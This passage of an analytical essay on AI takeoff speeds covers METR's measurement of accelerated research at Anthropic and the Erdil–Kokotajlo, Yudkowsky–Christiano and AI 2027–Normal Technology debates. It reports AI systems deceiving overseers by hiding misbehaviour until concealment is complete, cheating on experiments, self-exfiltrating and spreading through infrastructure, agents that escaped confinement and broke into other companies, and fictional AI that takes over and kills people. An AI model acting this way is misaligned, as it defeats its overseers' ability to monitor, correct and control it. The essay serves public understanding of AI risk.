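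| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

An elasticity of 0 is a strict bottleneck, where extra labour is useless without more chips. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, makes a similar point about coding. If the rest of a researcher's work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. A researcher who used to spend half their time on other work could at most double their output.

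With ten times the labour, elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give results that are hard to tell apart (2.7 and 3.2), but with a thousand times the labour the results differ almost fourfold. Companies could therefore get a large boost from AI researchers now and discover only later that they are approaching a limit. Past data are a weak guide to what would happen at that scale, because hardware and staff never differed by anything like a factor of a thousand.

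There is little direct evidence on substitution, and the joint paper acknowledged that it is mixed. Tillman and Davidson argue that AI companies hold the data needed to settle such questions and should publish it.

They also discuss how far a software explosion could go. One estimate relies on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing computing power between a larger network and more training data. Applied to brains, the rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Tillman doubts the estimate. Davidson thinks shortages of data would not stop an explosion.

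### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews at the company and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use.

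METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, to compare the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate in earlier years.

| Method | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
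| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors also mattered in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in the computing power used for training. They also report that METR found no bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress.

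This supports Kokotajlo's view, and it surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% this year.

But outsiders cannot properly check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot verify METR's statement that it saw no bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

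Another weakness is that the evidence for acceleration depends on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show one sudden improvement, with Anthropic's Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The data on unreleased models rule out that interpretation. The lower figure for all developers is harder to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

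The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant but is unsure how well it applies to more complex work. METR reports that AI working alone cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon could.

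Even if the rate really has doubled, that doesn't show whether r is above 1, because AI research can become faster without continuing to accelerate. When capable AI systems join a research team, the sudden increase in labour speeds up progress whatever r is. It becomes clear only later whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. A second doubling of the rate, without a matching increase in hardware, would be much better evidence for Kokotajlo's view than the first.

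### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra did not work on METR's assessment, but she thinks it implies a much larger change in the work of Anthropic's researchers than a doubling suggests.

Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth, and computing power continues to grow at its old rate. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast. Cotra estimates the speedup in algorithms at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration is due to AI. On her square-root assumption, researchers must then get 4 to 9 times as much done. Anthropic is also using up the easy ideas more quickly, so the difficulty of finding new ones is rising faster than before. Her final guess is that researchers must get about 10 times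 as much done, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

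Erdil could use the same arithmetic, because if ten times the labour only doubles the pace, extra labour is already bringing much smaller gains. If algorithms and hardware contribute equally, quadrupling the original pace would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast, which would take about 49 times the original labour, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI may well supply that much labour. But Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that labour and computing power have equal weight, and with an elasticity of 0.5 no amount of labour could even triple the pace at which algorithms improve on fixed hardware.

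The result may soon have practical consequences. Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it will meet when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

### What Google DeepMind reported

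Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gave a different account. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

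If AI writes most of the code and progress is no faster, something other than writing code must be limiting progress, perhaps experiments or human judgement. The companies may also be at different stages. Anthropic could be getting more out of automation because its research agents are better or more widely used, in which case Google DeepMind would see the same acceleration later.

On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, appeared to contradict the October finding. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve later AI systems.

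AI can help with all of that without accelerating progress. It may only replace effort that the company would otherwise have needed to keep up its usual pace, as Lambert expects. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing changes since October, or speaking less precisely than a safety report requires. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but outsiders cannot examine the internal index behind this trend or the one behind Anthropic's.

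### How Erdil's dates have moved

Erdil's forecasts have moved towards Kokotajlo's for three years.

| Conversation | Milestone | Erdil's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, with Kokotajlo and Cotra | AI that can do any remote job | About 40 years away |
| 2025, with Matthew Barnett | AI that can do any remote job | About 30 years away |
| 2025, with Patel and Tamay Besiroglu | AI that can do all remote work | Around 2045 |
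| November 2026, with Kokotajlo and Patel | Full automation | 2040 |

At face value, the date moved from about 2063 to 2040, but the real change could be larger because full automation may be a harder milestone than doing every remote job. Erdil's two 2025 estimates for the same milestone differ by about ten years, so shifts of a few years mean little.

Erdil's 2025 debate with Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI, comes much closer to a disagreement about speed alone. Both thought AI would transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work of every kind, and both rejected the idea that a "country of geniuses" would change everything through its discoveries. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, Erdil said about 35 years and Barnett 10 to 15. Barnett's timeline was about as far from Erdil's as from Amodei's, but he agreed with Erdil, not Amodei,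 about the path.

Erdil gave late dates because of what AI still couldn't do. He thought evolution had spent far longer on abilities everyone shares, such as handling objects and adapting a plan when something goes wrong, than on rare ones such as chess or higher mathematics. He therefore expected the common abilities to be harder to automate, even though they look unimpressive. For example, Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get through a cave in Pokémon Red, but got stuck there for days when it played the game. He also thought automating mathematics would remove only one of perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks to new technology.

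Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil, estimated how long the missing abilities might take to develop. In their conversation with Patel, he said AI had gained a major ability, such as language or abstract reasoning, about once every three years over the previous decade. Each had required roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power. He thought the economy could support another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase before data centres and chip factories took up a substantial share of world output. If general competence needed several more such abilities, progress would have to continue after the easy growth in hardware had ended.

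Barnett asked why Erdil didn't move his forecast all the way, since his changes seemed to go in only one direction. Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to show a bias. He said revenue had been the most informative evidence for him. In 2023 he had expected leading AI companies to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year after about a decade. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $90 billion.

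In 2025 Erdil said that AI seemed very far from being able to download an unfamiliar game from Steam and play it. Besiroglu said that seeing AI finish such a game would change his mind substantially. Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on Steam by 2027, but still gives 2040 as his median for full automation. He evidently thinks that a lot of work will remain after AI can handle unfamiliar games, or that the remaining abilities will arrive slowly.

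His view of the path seems to have moved too. In 2025 Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because changes in farming, transport, law and finance had mattered as much as raw power. In Patel's summary, both men thought an intelligence explosion implausible but were convinced that explosive economic growth would come. A 10–20% chance within three years is low, but too high for something one considers implausible.

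### Agreement on preparing, with two disagreements left

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different. In Patel's summary, both think the situation is "crazy enough" that civilisation has to take it seriously and needs a sensible plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

None of this requires them to agree about the loop, because even Erdil's lowest figure is high enough to justify preparing.

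But their different probabilities may affect which preparations are worthwhile. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, whereas Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially. Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo. He also calls for a pause, and Erdil named him as someone with whom he has the same disagreement. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Someone who expects the explosion to start next year has to decide about a pause now, while someone who expects it later, if at all, can wait for better evidence and wider public support.

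The next three years may not settle who is right. Suppose Erdil gives an explosion a 15% chance and Kokotajlo gives it 50%. If no explosion happens, that would favour Erdil by a factor of only 1.7 (85% to 50%), while an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by a factor of 3.3 (50% to 15%). Measuring whether AI progress keeps accelerating on the same hardware would be more useful than waiting, because it would give evidence about whether automated research speeds itself up.

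Another crux in the podcast has little to do with r. The two men disagree about how well future AI systems, which may vastly outnumber and outthink people, would treat us, and about how much reassurance to take from the fact that current systems mostly seem nice. They also discussed whether misalignment would slow down recursive self-improvement. A company gains little from a million automated researchers if they cheat on their experiments or pursue aims of their own, and it may have to keep people checking their work. But if these faults are hard to notice, the company may hand over the work anyway.

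## Yudkowsky and Christiano on gradual or sudden change

Even if automated AI research speeds itself up, takeoff could be gradual or sudden. Paul Christiano long expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy for years before superintelligence arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected life to go on much as usual until one laboratory's system abruptly outclassed everyone.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later ran AI safety at a US government institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

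### How a slow takeoff can come sooner

AI Impacts points out that the criteria for saying takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous. Christiano gives a more precise definition in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year and the world economy now grows by about 3%.

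The invented figures below compare a gradual world with a sudden one. Output in both is 100 at the end of 2027.

| Year | Growth in the gradual world | Output in the gradual world | Output in the sudden world (3% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% | 105 | 103 |
| 2029 | 10% | 116 | 106 |
| 2030 | 18% | 136 | 109 |
| 2031 | 25% | 170 | 113 |
| 2032 | 40% | 239 | 116 |
| 2033 | 70% | 405 | 119 |
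| 2034 | 120% | 892 | 123 |

In the gradual world, people see growth rise every year from 2028. Output more than doubles between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032, before the first calendar year in which it doubles, 2034, so this is a slow takeoff. In the sudden world, output keeps growing at 3% a year until 2038, when it increases tenfold in one year, so people could reasonably call AI overhyped as late as 2037.

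Whether a takeoff is gradual or sudden doesn't depend on when it happens. If the growth in the gradual scenario came twenty years later, the takeoff would still be slow, and a tenfold jump in 2029 would still be sudden.

Christiano summed up his point as "slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky thought this was misleading. He argued that a slow takeoff brings large effects earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect those effects at a later date. The table shows only that a slow takeoff can come sooner, and Yudkowsky is right that nothing guarantees it will.

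World output is also an imperfect guide to AI progress. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If AI makes up 0.05% of world output and grows twentyfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%, total output grows by 4% in the first year, 21% in the second and 304% in the third. AI's part grows at the same rate throughout, but this counts as a sudden takeoff because total output didn't double over four years before doubling in one.

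### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in writing whether AI would bring gradual or sudden change in September 2021. Ajeya Cotra joined them for part of the debate, and MIRI published the transcripts. Christiano had already written in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He thought weaker systems would have transformed the world by then.

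Yudkowsky's main evidence against this is human evolution. He reckons that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of our impact on the world. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet much the same brains can build nuclear power stations. A small addition to a design can therefore bring a huge range of new abilities at once, and AI developers might stumble on such an addition.

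Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that an ability can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, he argued, so if general intelligence helps, they will build in a crude form of it as early as they can. Yudkowsky answered that developers' efforts don't remove the jump in ability from the space of possible designs, so they may still hit it while aiming for gradual improvement.

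They also read the fossil record differently. Christiano guesses that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having bigger brains with more neurons, and notes that primate brains had been growing faster and faster long before humans appeared. Yudkowsky objects that if size were enough, dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because extra brain tissue is a relatively small burden for a large animal. He concludes that our ancestors had better algorithms, which made a larger brain worth having. For AI, Christiano's reading suggests steady returns from scaling, while Yudkowsky's suggests that one missing insight could make existing computing power far more valuable.

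Yudkowsky compares the arrival of that insight to a nuclear reactor becoming critical. If each fission sets off 0.999 others on average, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 rounds, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. Reactors just below and just above the threshold are nearly identical, but the reaction keeps growing in only one of them. AI that improves itself could have a similar threshold, as in the models of returns to research.

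### Christiano's case for continuity

Christiano's argument for gradual change relies on competition. Suppose a company could spend a large sum on training an AI that can take over the world. Six months earlier, another company could probably have spent half as much on a system that only transforms the economy, and made enormous profits. Because many developers want such profits, somebody will build each valuable intermediate system before anyone builds one that can take over the world.

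Christiano thinks big leaps happen mostly where few people have been trying, and that DeepMind's Go programs leapt ahead because hardly anyone had invested in computer Go. He first estimated that AlphaZero, a later version, was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. After rechecking the figures, he raised this to about ten years and conceded that the difference was large. He still expects such leaps to become rarer as billions of dollars flow into AI.

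Yudkowsky doubts that the money will go to the right place. He thinks one group can find the decisive idea even in a crowded field. Companies were spending heavily on better software in general when a small team built AlphaGo, and the Wright brothers were a tiny part of all the work on transport. Christiano considers the atomic bomb about as sudden as a technology can be, and even that took years, tens of billions of dollars and a country with a large share of the world's military spending.

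Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to finding the crux of their disagreement when they discussed how long an AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. Christiano expects this time to fall smoothly, perhaps by half each year. At that rate, a system that needs two years would appear 13 years before one that needs two hours, so the slower system would reach superintelligence first. Yudkowsky agrees that the slower system would appear earlier, but not that it would appear more than two years earlier. Cotra suggested that the two disagreed less about the technology than they seemed to, since Yudkowsky also thought that going from subhuman to superhuman AI might take a couple of years. They disagreed more about how much the intermediate systems would change the world.

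Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly about regulation. Yudkowsky observed that designing a vaccine can take a day but getting permission to sell it can take years. He expected that moderately clever AI wouldn't be allowed to build houses either, so growth would stay ordinary until AI was strong enough to bypass human institutions. Christiano replied that faster growth would start in industries such as chips, robots and solar panels, where approval matters less. He thought computing hardware, software and the research behind them would probably reach 10–20% of world output before AI took over the work of improving AI.

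### Looking for something to bet on

Both men struggled to find a disagreement they could settle before any takeoff. Yudkowsky is much more confident about what happens once AI is far more capable than people than about the years before, so few near-term events would surprise him. Christiano complained that someone who makes no predictions in advance should not claim afterwards that events proved him right.

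Yudkowsky and Christiano compared forecasts for coding assistants, which were new in 2021. Christiano expected OpenAI's Codex to quickly reach revenue of somewhat under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. Doubling from $10 million in 2021 gives $320 million in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue from all products passed $90 billion. AI coding revenue has almost certainly outgrown Christiano's forecast, although it grew fast from a small base rather than jumping suddenly from nothing.

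They also considered betting on whether world output would grow 10% in a year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely, and Yudkowsky was willing to count it as a sign that Christiano was right. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only when the world ended. He later listed other outcomes he thought more likely if Christiano was right, including programmers earning $10 million a year and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and that he didn't expect a training run that large before people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. After their discussions, Yudkowsky still partly misunderstood Christiano's predictions.

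They finally settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six very hard problems for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their odds. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold, and a 4% chance that it could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold. Christiano initially gave a lower figure but raised it after looking at past problems and seeing that an AI might get lucky with an easy set.

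In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad under exam conditions, with no tools or internet access. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying the company had not used a narrow method built for the task. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also reached gold, scoring 35 out of 42 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026), and Christiano conceded to Yudkowsky.

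Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky as a forecaster by a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (92% to 84%). A factor of two is modest evidence, and both men had thought gold unlikely.

The result was also weak evidence about takeoff, for reasons Christiano gave in advance. Few companies had invested in theorem proving, so a surprise there would not test his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields. Theorem proving also wasn't worth much money, so it couldn't test whether valuable abilities attract investment early. Even so, he planned to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold by 2025, because that would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI more than the slow pace of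 scaling does.

AI's progress in mathematics fits both accounts. AI reached the contest's silver standard in 2024 and gold in 2025, then solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. These visible steps, about a year apart, fit Christiano's account of gradual change, and he had said that silver or bronze wouldn't surprise him. But in little more than two years AI also went from below the best school students to solving a problem that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades, which is the quick passage through the human range that Yudkowsky predicted.

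### Christiano in November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

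He was more specific a few days later, when he gave Patel his one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises a takeover scenario in which a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built it, copies itself onto outside computers and spreads through internet infrastructure. Häggström adds that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is.

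Many people who know Christiano's earlier work will think he has changed only the date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that, "except for the timing", Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. This view is right about the mechanism. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that Christiano expects AI itself to accelerate progress, as he did in 2021. In his 2021 example, each improvement takes a year while people do the research, but once AI takes over, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three. If the times keep halving, all the improvements after AI takes over take at most a year in total (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). So a forecast of superintelligence within a year follows from his earlier view if AI is about to take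 over the research.

But the new date also makes a slow takeoff less likely by his own definition. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and doubles world output during 2028. For the takeoff to be slow, output would have to double between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027. If it grew about 3% in each of the first three years, it would have to grow 83% in 2027. The takeoff could still be slow if superintelligence needed many years to build factories and power plants, but in Christiano's scenario AI can overthrow governments within a year, which leaves little time for the economy to change first.

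AI also hasn't taken over as much of the economy as he expected. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so 10–20% of it would be at least $10 trillion, over a hundred times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn. In 2021 he described a version of sudden takeoff in which AI speeds up its own development before earlier systems have had any physical effect on the economy, and called it coherent but rather unlikely. His one-in-three forecast now looks a lot like that scenario.

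Christiano therefore expected a gradual takeoff partly because of his timeline, which left time for trillions of dollars of investment and for adoption across many industries. When Yudkowsky asked in 2021 how he would react if "all hell" broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano said some important assumptions behind his prediction would have failed. He still seems to think the technology improves step by step, but he is now much less inclined to expect the economy to keep up with it. He told Patel there was very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth".

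### Yudkowsky on the same years

Yudkowsky has not adopted Christiano's picture of gradual change, although he accepts that the years before superintelligence may contain a lot of it. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, argue that human-level AI will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. They cite the precedent of Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against even the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. They give no firm date for AI more capable than any human, but they would not rule it out within a year or two and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades.

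*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. It describes AI agents that learned to automate hours of programming work, then a model that could hack like a national government, then OpenAI agents that escaped their confinement in May and were breaking into other companies by July. Christiano could have cited the same events as evidence that the danger becomes visible in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

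This isn't a concession by Yudkowsky. Even in 2021 he allowed for a period of strange, half-capable systems before the end, and said he was more pessimistic than Christiano about whether people would notice what was happening. The slow disclosure of the escapes supports him on that. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the situation had been much worse than that account implied. By then about three months had passed since the first escapes, a quarter of the time in which Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive.

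### Warnings, and time to act on them

If change is gradual, developers can study failures in systems that are too weak to do lasting damage, and governments can see evidence before they have to act. Several companies are also likely to have similar systems, so no single one can dominate. After a sudden jump, safety methods would have to work the first time, without having been tested on a comparable system. Someone who expects a jump therefore has more reason to want strict limits in advance, even if they think the jump is decades away.

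But gradual progress in ability does not guarantee gradual warnings. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act against its developers. If it can hide only 95% of what it does, it has good reason to behave well until it can hide everything. A slight improvement in its ability to conceal would then change its behaviour completely, and the developers may have taken the earlier good behaviour as evidence that their methods worked. Earlier failures are most useful as warnings when they come from systems not yet clever enough to hide them.

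Gradual change can also be too fast to manage. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, whose face is continuous. He discusses a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Four years might be enough to pass a law or replace a faulty training method, but not to try several and learn from the results.

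Time helps only if developers can use it to stop. Christiano told Patel that the leading companies' security is too weak to let them do this. If one of them built a dangerous system and delayed its release, another country might steal the system or the methods behind it, putting the company under pressure to continue. He therefore wants companies to halt work on better algorithms before the intelligence explosion, until they can protect what they have. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano once expected years of visibly transformative AI before the most dangerous systems, but he now wants a pause before the economy has shown much sign of that transformation.

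## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology on how AI changes the world

Christiano now thinks AI could overpower governments before it has changed much of the economy. Whether that can happen depends on how AI spreads beyond the laboratory, and two texts from April 2025 present opposing views of this. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, one company automates its own research, builds superintelligence by the end of 2027 and begins to transform the economy in 2028. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform society and that people can stay in control of it.

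### The two accounts

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander wrote *AI 2027* as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, so each system helps build the next.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with people working without AI |
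|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Useful coding agents | 1.5 times |
| March 2027 | AI that outperforms the best programmers | 4 times |
| June 2027 | AI that does most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | AI that outperforms any human AI researcher | 50 times |

In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Its authors thought that year's events could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

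By then the company's researchers have found signs that their AI is working against them, but an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using it. The AI's successor wins the trust of officials by giving excellent advice. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of losing to the other, waive regulations in special economic zones where robots build factories that make more robots. The zones' output doubles in about a year, whereas the world economy takes about twenty. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. AI 2027 also has an alternative ending in which the company slows down and people remain in control.

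Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages by which AI changes the world. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and the technology spreads as organisations, laws and habits adapt to it. Improving the earlier stages requires experience from the later ones. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn safely on real roads. If most valuable work is more like driving than chess, a company cannot develop superintelligence solely inside its own data centres.

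### How far AI can surpass people

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that this will put AI far ahead of people at most important tasks. People lose to computers at chess because they calculate too slowly. In forecasting an election, however, most of the remaining error may come from chance, and trained people may already be close to the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

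Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so it would be strange if they had reached the limit of how well it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that better tools, including AI, improve it.

This reply makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that copies an AI's forecasts will always do as well as the AI. A fair test would give the team only simple tools, as the original prediction suggests. Another would check whether people with full access to the AI can improve on its forecasts. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, people can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

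Kokotajlo thinks AI could transform the world without being far better than people at anything. In his June 2025 debate with Narayanan, Bankless' *AI DEBATE*, he defined superintelligence as AI that is at least slightly better than the best people at every relevant task, including pursuing goals independently. He compared it to a million aliens, each a little more able than the best humans, whose numbers double every six months. At that rate, they would outnumber humanity in about six and a half years.

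He also doubts that the best people are near the limit in most fields. He estimates that SpaceX progresses about five times as fast as older companies such as Boeing. He argues that when a few performers are so far ahead of the rest, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay just above them. Narayanan answered that this advantage shrinks inside a larger process. For example, a faster surgeon barely speeds up a hospital, because other steps then limit its speed.

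Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion matters less than it seems to, because the events of *AI 2027* could happen even if they are right. The AI Futures Project deliberately avoided a plot in which AI can talk anyone into anything. It says the story would still make sense if its superintelligence were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

### From ability to power

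Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what an AI system can do, from power, its ability to change the world around it. They point out that modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, which comes from knowledge, tools and institutions. An AI system likewise needs access, money and authority before it can do much, and people decide whether to grant them.

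People who worry about superintelligence usually assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power, so they try to make sure it has the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining power. They suggest methods used in other kinds of engineering, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access its task requires. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

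Narayanan and Kokotajlo disagreed most sharply about this in the debate. Narayanan said of the alien colony that "all of that is a choice", and he thinks people will not make it. He argued that we don't have to let large groups of AI systems operate unsupervised or control resources, and that we can use some AI systems to guard against others. Kokotajlo agreed that capability and power are separate in principle, but he expects them to go together in practice. He argued that once a company has superintelligence, it will tell the government that China is about to deploy its own, and the government will give way.

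Kokotajlo and Narayanan also disagreed about whose decisions matter. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to neglect the necessary safeguards during an intelligence explosion. Narayanan thinks this matters much less, because hospitals, banks and law firms will decide how much authority to give AI. He cited Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information. He said fear of such liability will force organisations to find ways to control AI before they use it for anything serious.

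This argument works well for AI that an airline buys. It is weaker for AI that a company uses in its own research, because there is no customer who could sue and outsiders may not know what the system is doing. *AI 2027* sets the decisive events inside one company for this reason. The OpenAI agents that escaped their confinement in 2026 also came from a developer rather than a careless customer.

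### What limits the pace of adoption

Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings, production lines and jobs around electricity. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly.

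A hypothetical drug illustrates the dispute. Suppose it takes two years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work 50 times faster, the total falls only from ten years to about eight. If the government also allows trials and approval to take just two years, the total falls to about two, and most of the time saved comes from that political decision.

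Kokotajlo expects governments to make many such decisions. His precedent is the Second World War, when the United States cut regulations and converted car factories to make aircraft. He assumes superintelligent managers could do a similar conversion in a third to a fifth of the time. Narayanan thinks the public would refuse, since most people want neither the utopia nor the catastrophe that AI developers describe.

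Narayanan also worries that *AI 2027* could help cause the race it describes by convincing each country that the other will not hold back. Kokotajlo said if he regrets the scenario on his deathbed, this will probably be why. He published it anyway because he thinks the companies are already aiming for such a future and silence would not stop them.

### What the two sides agreed on

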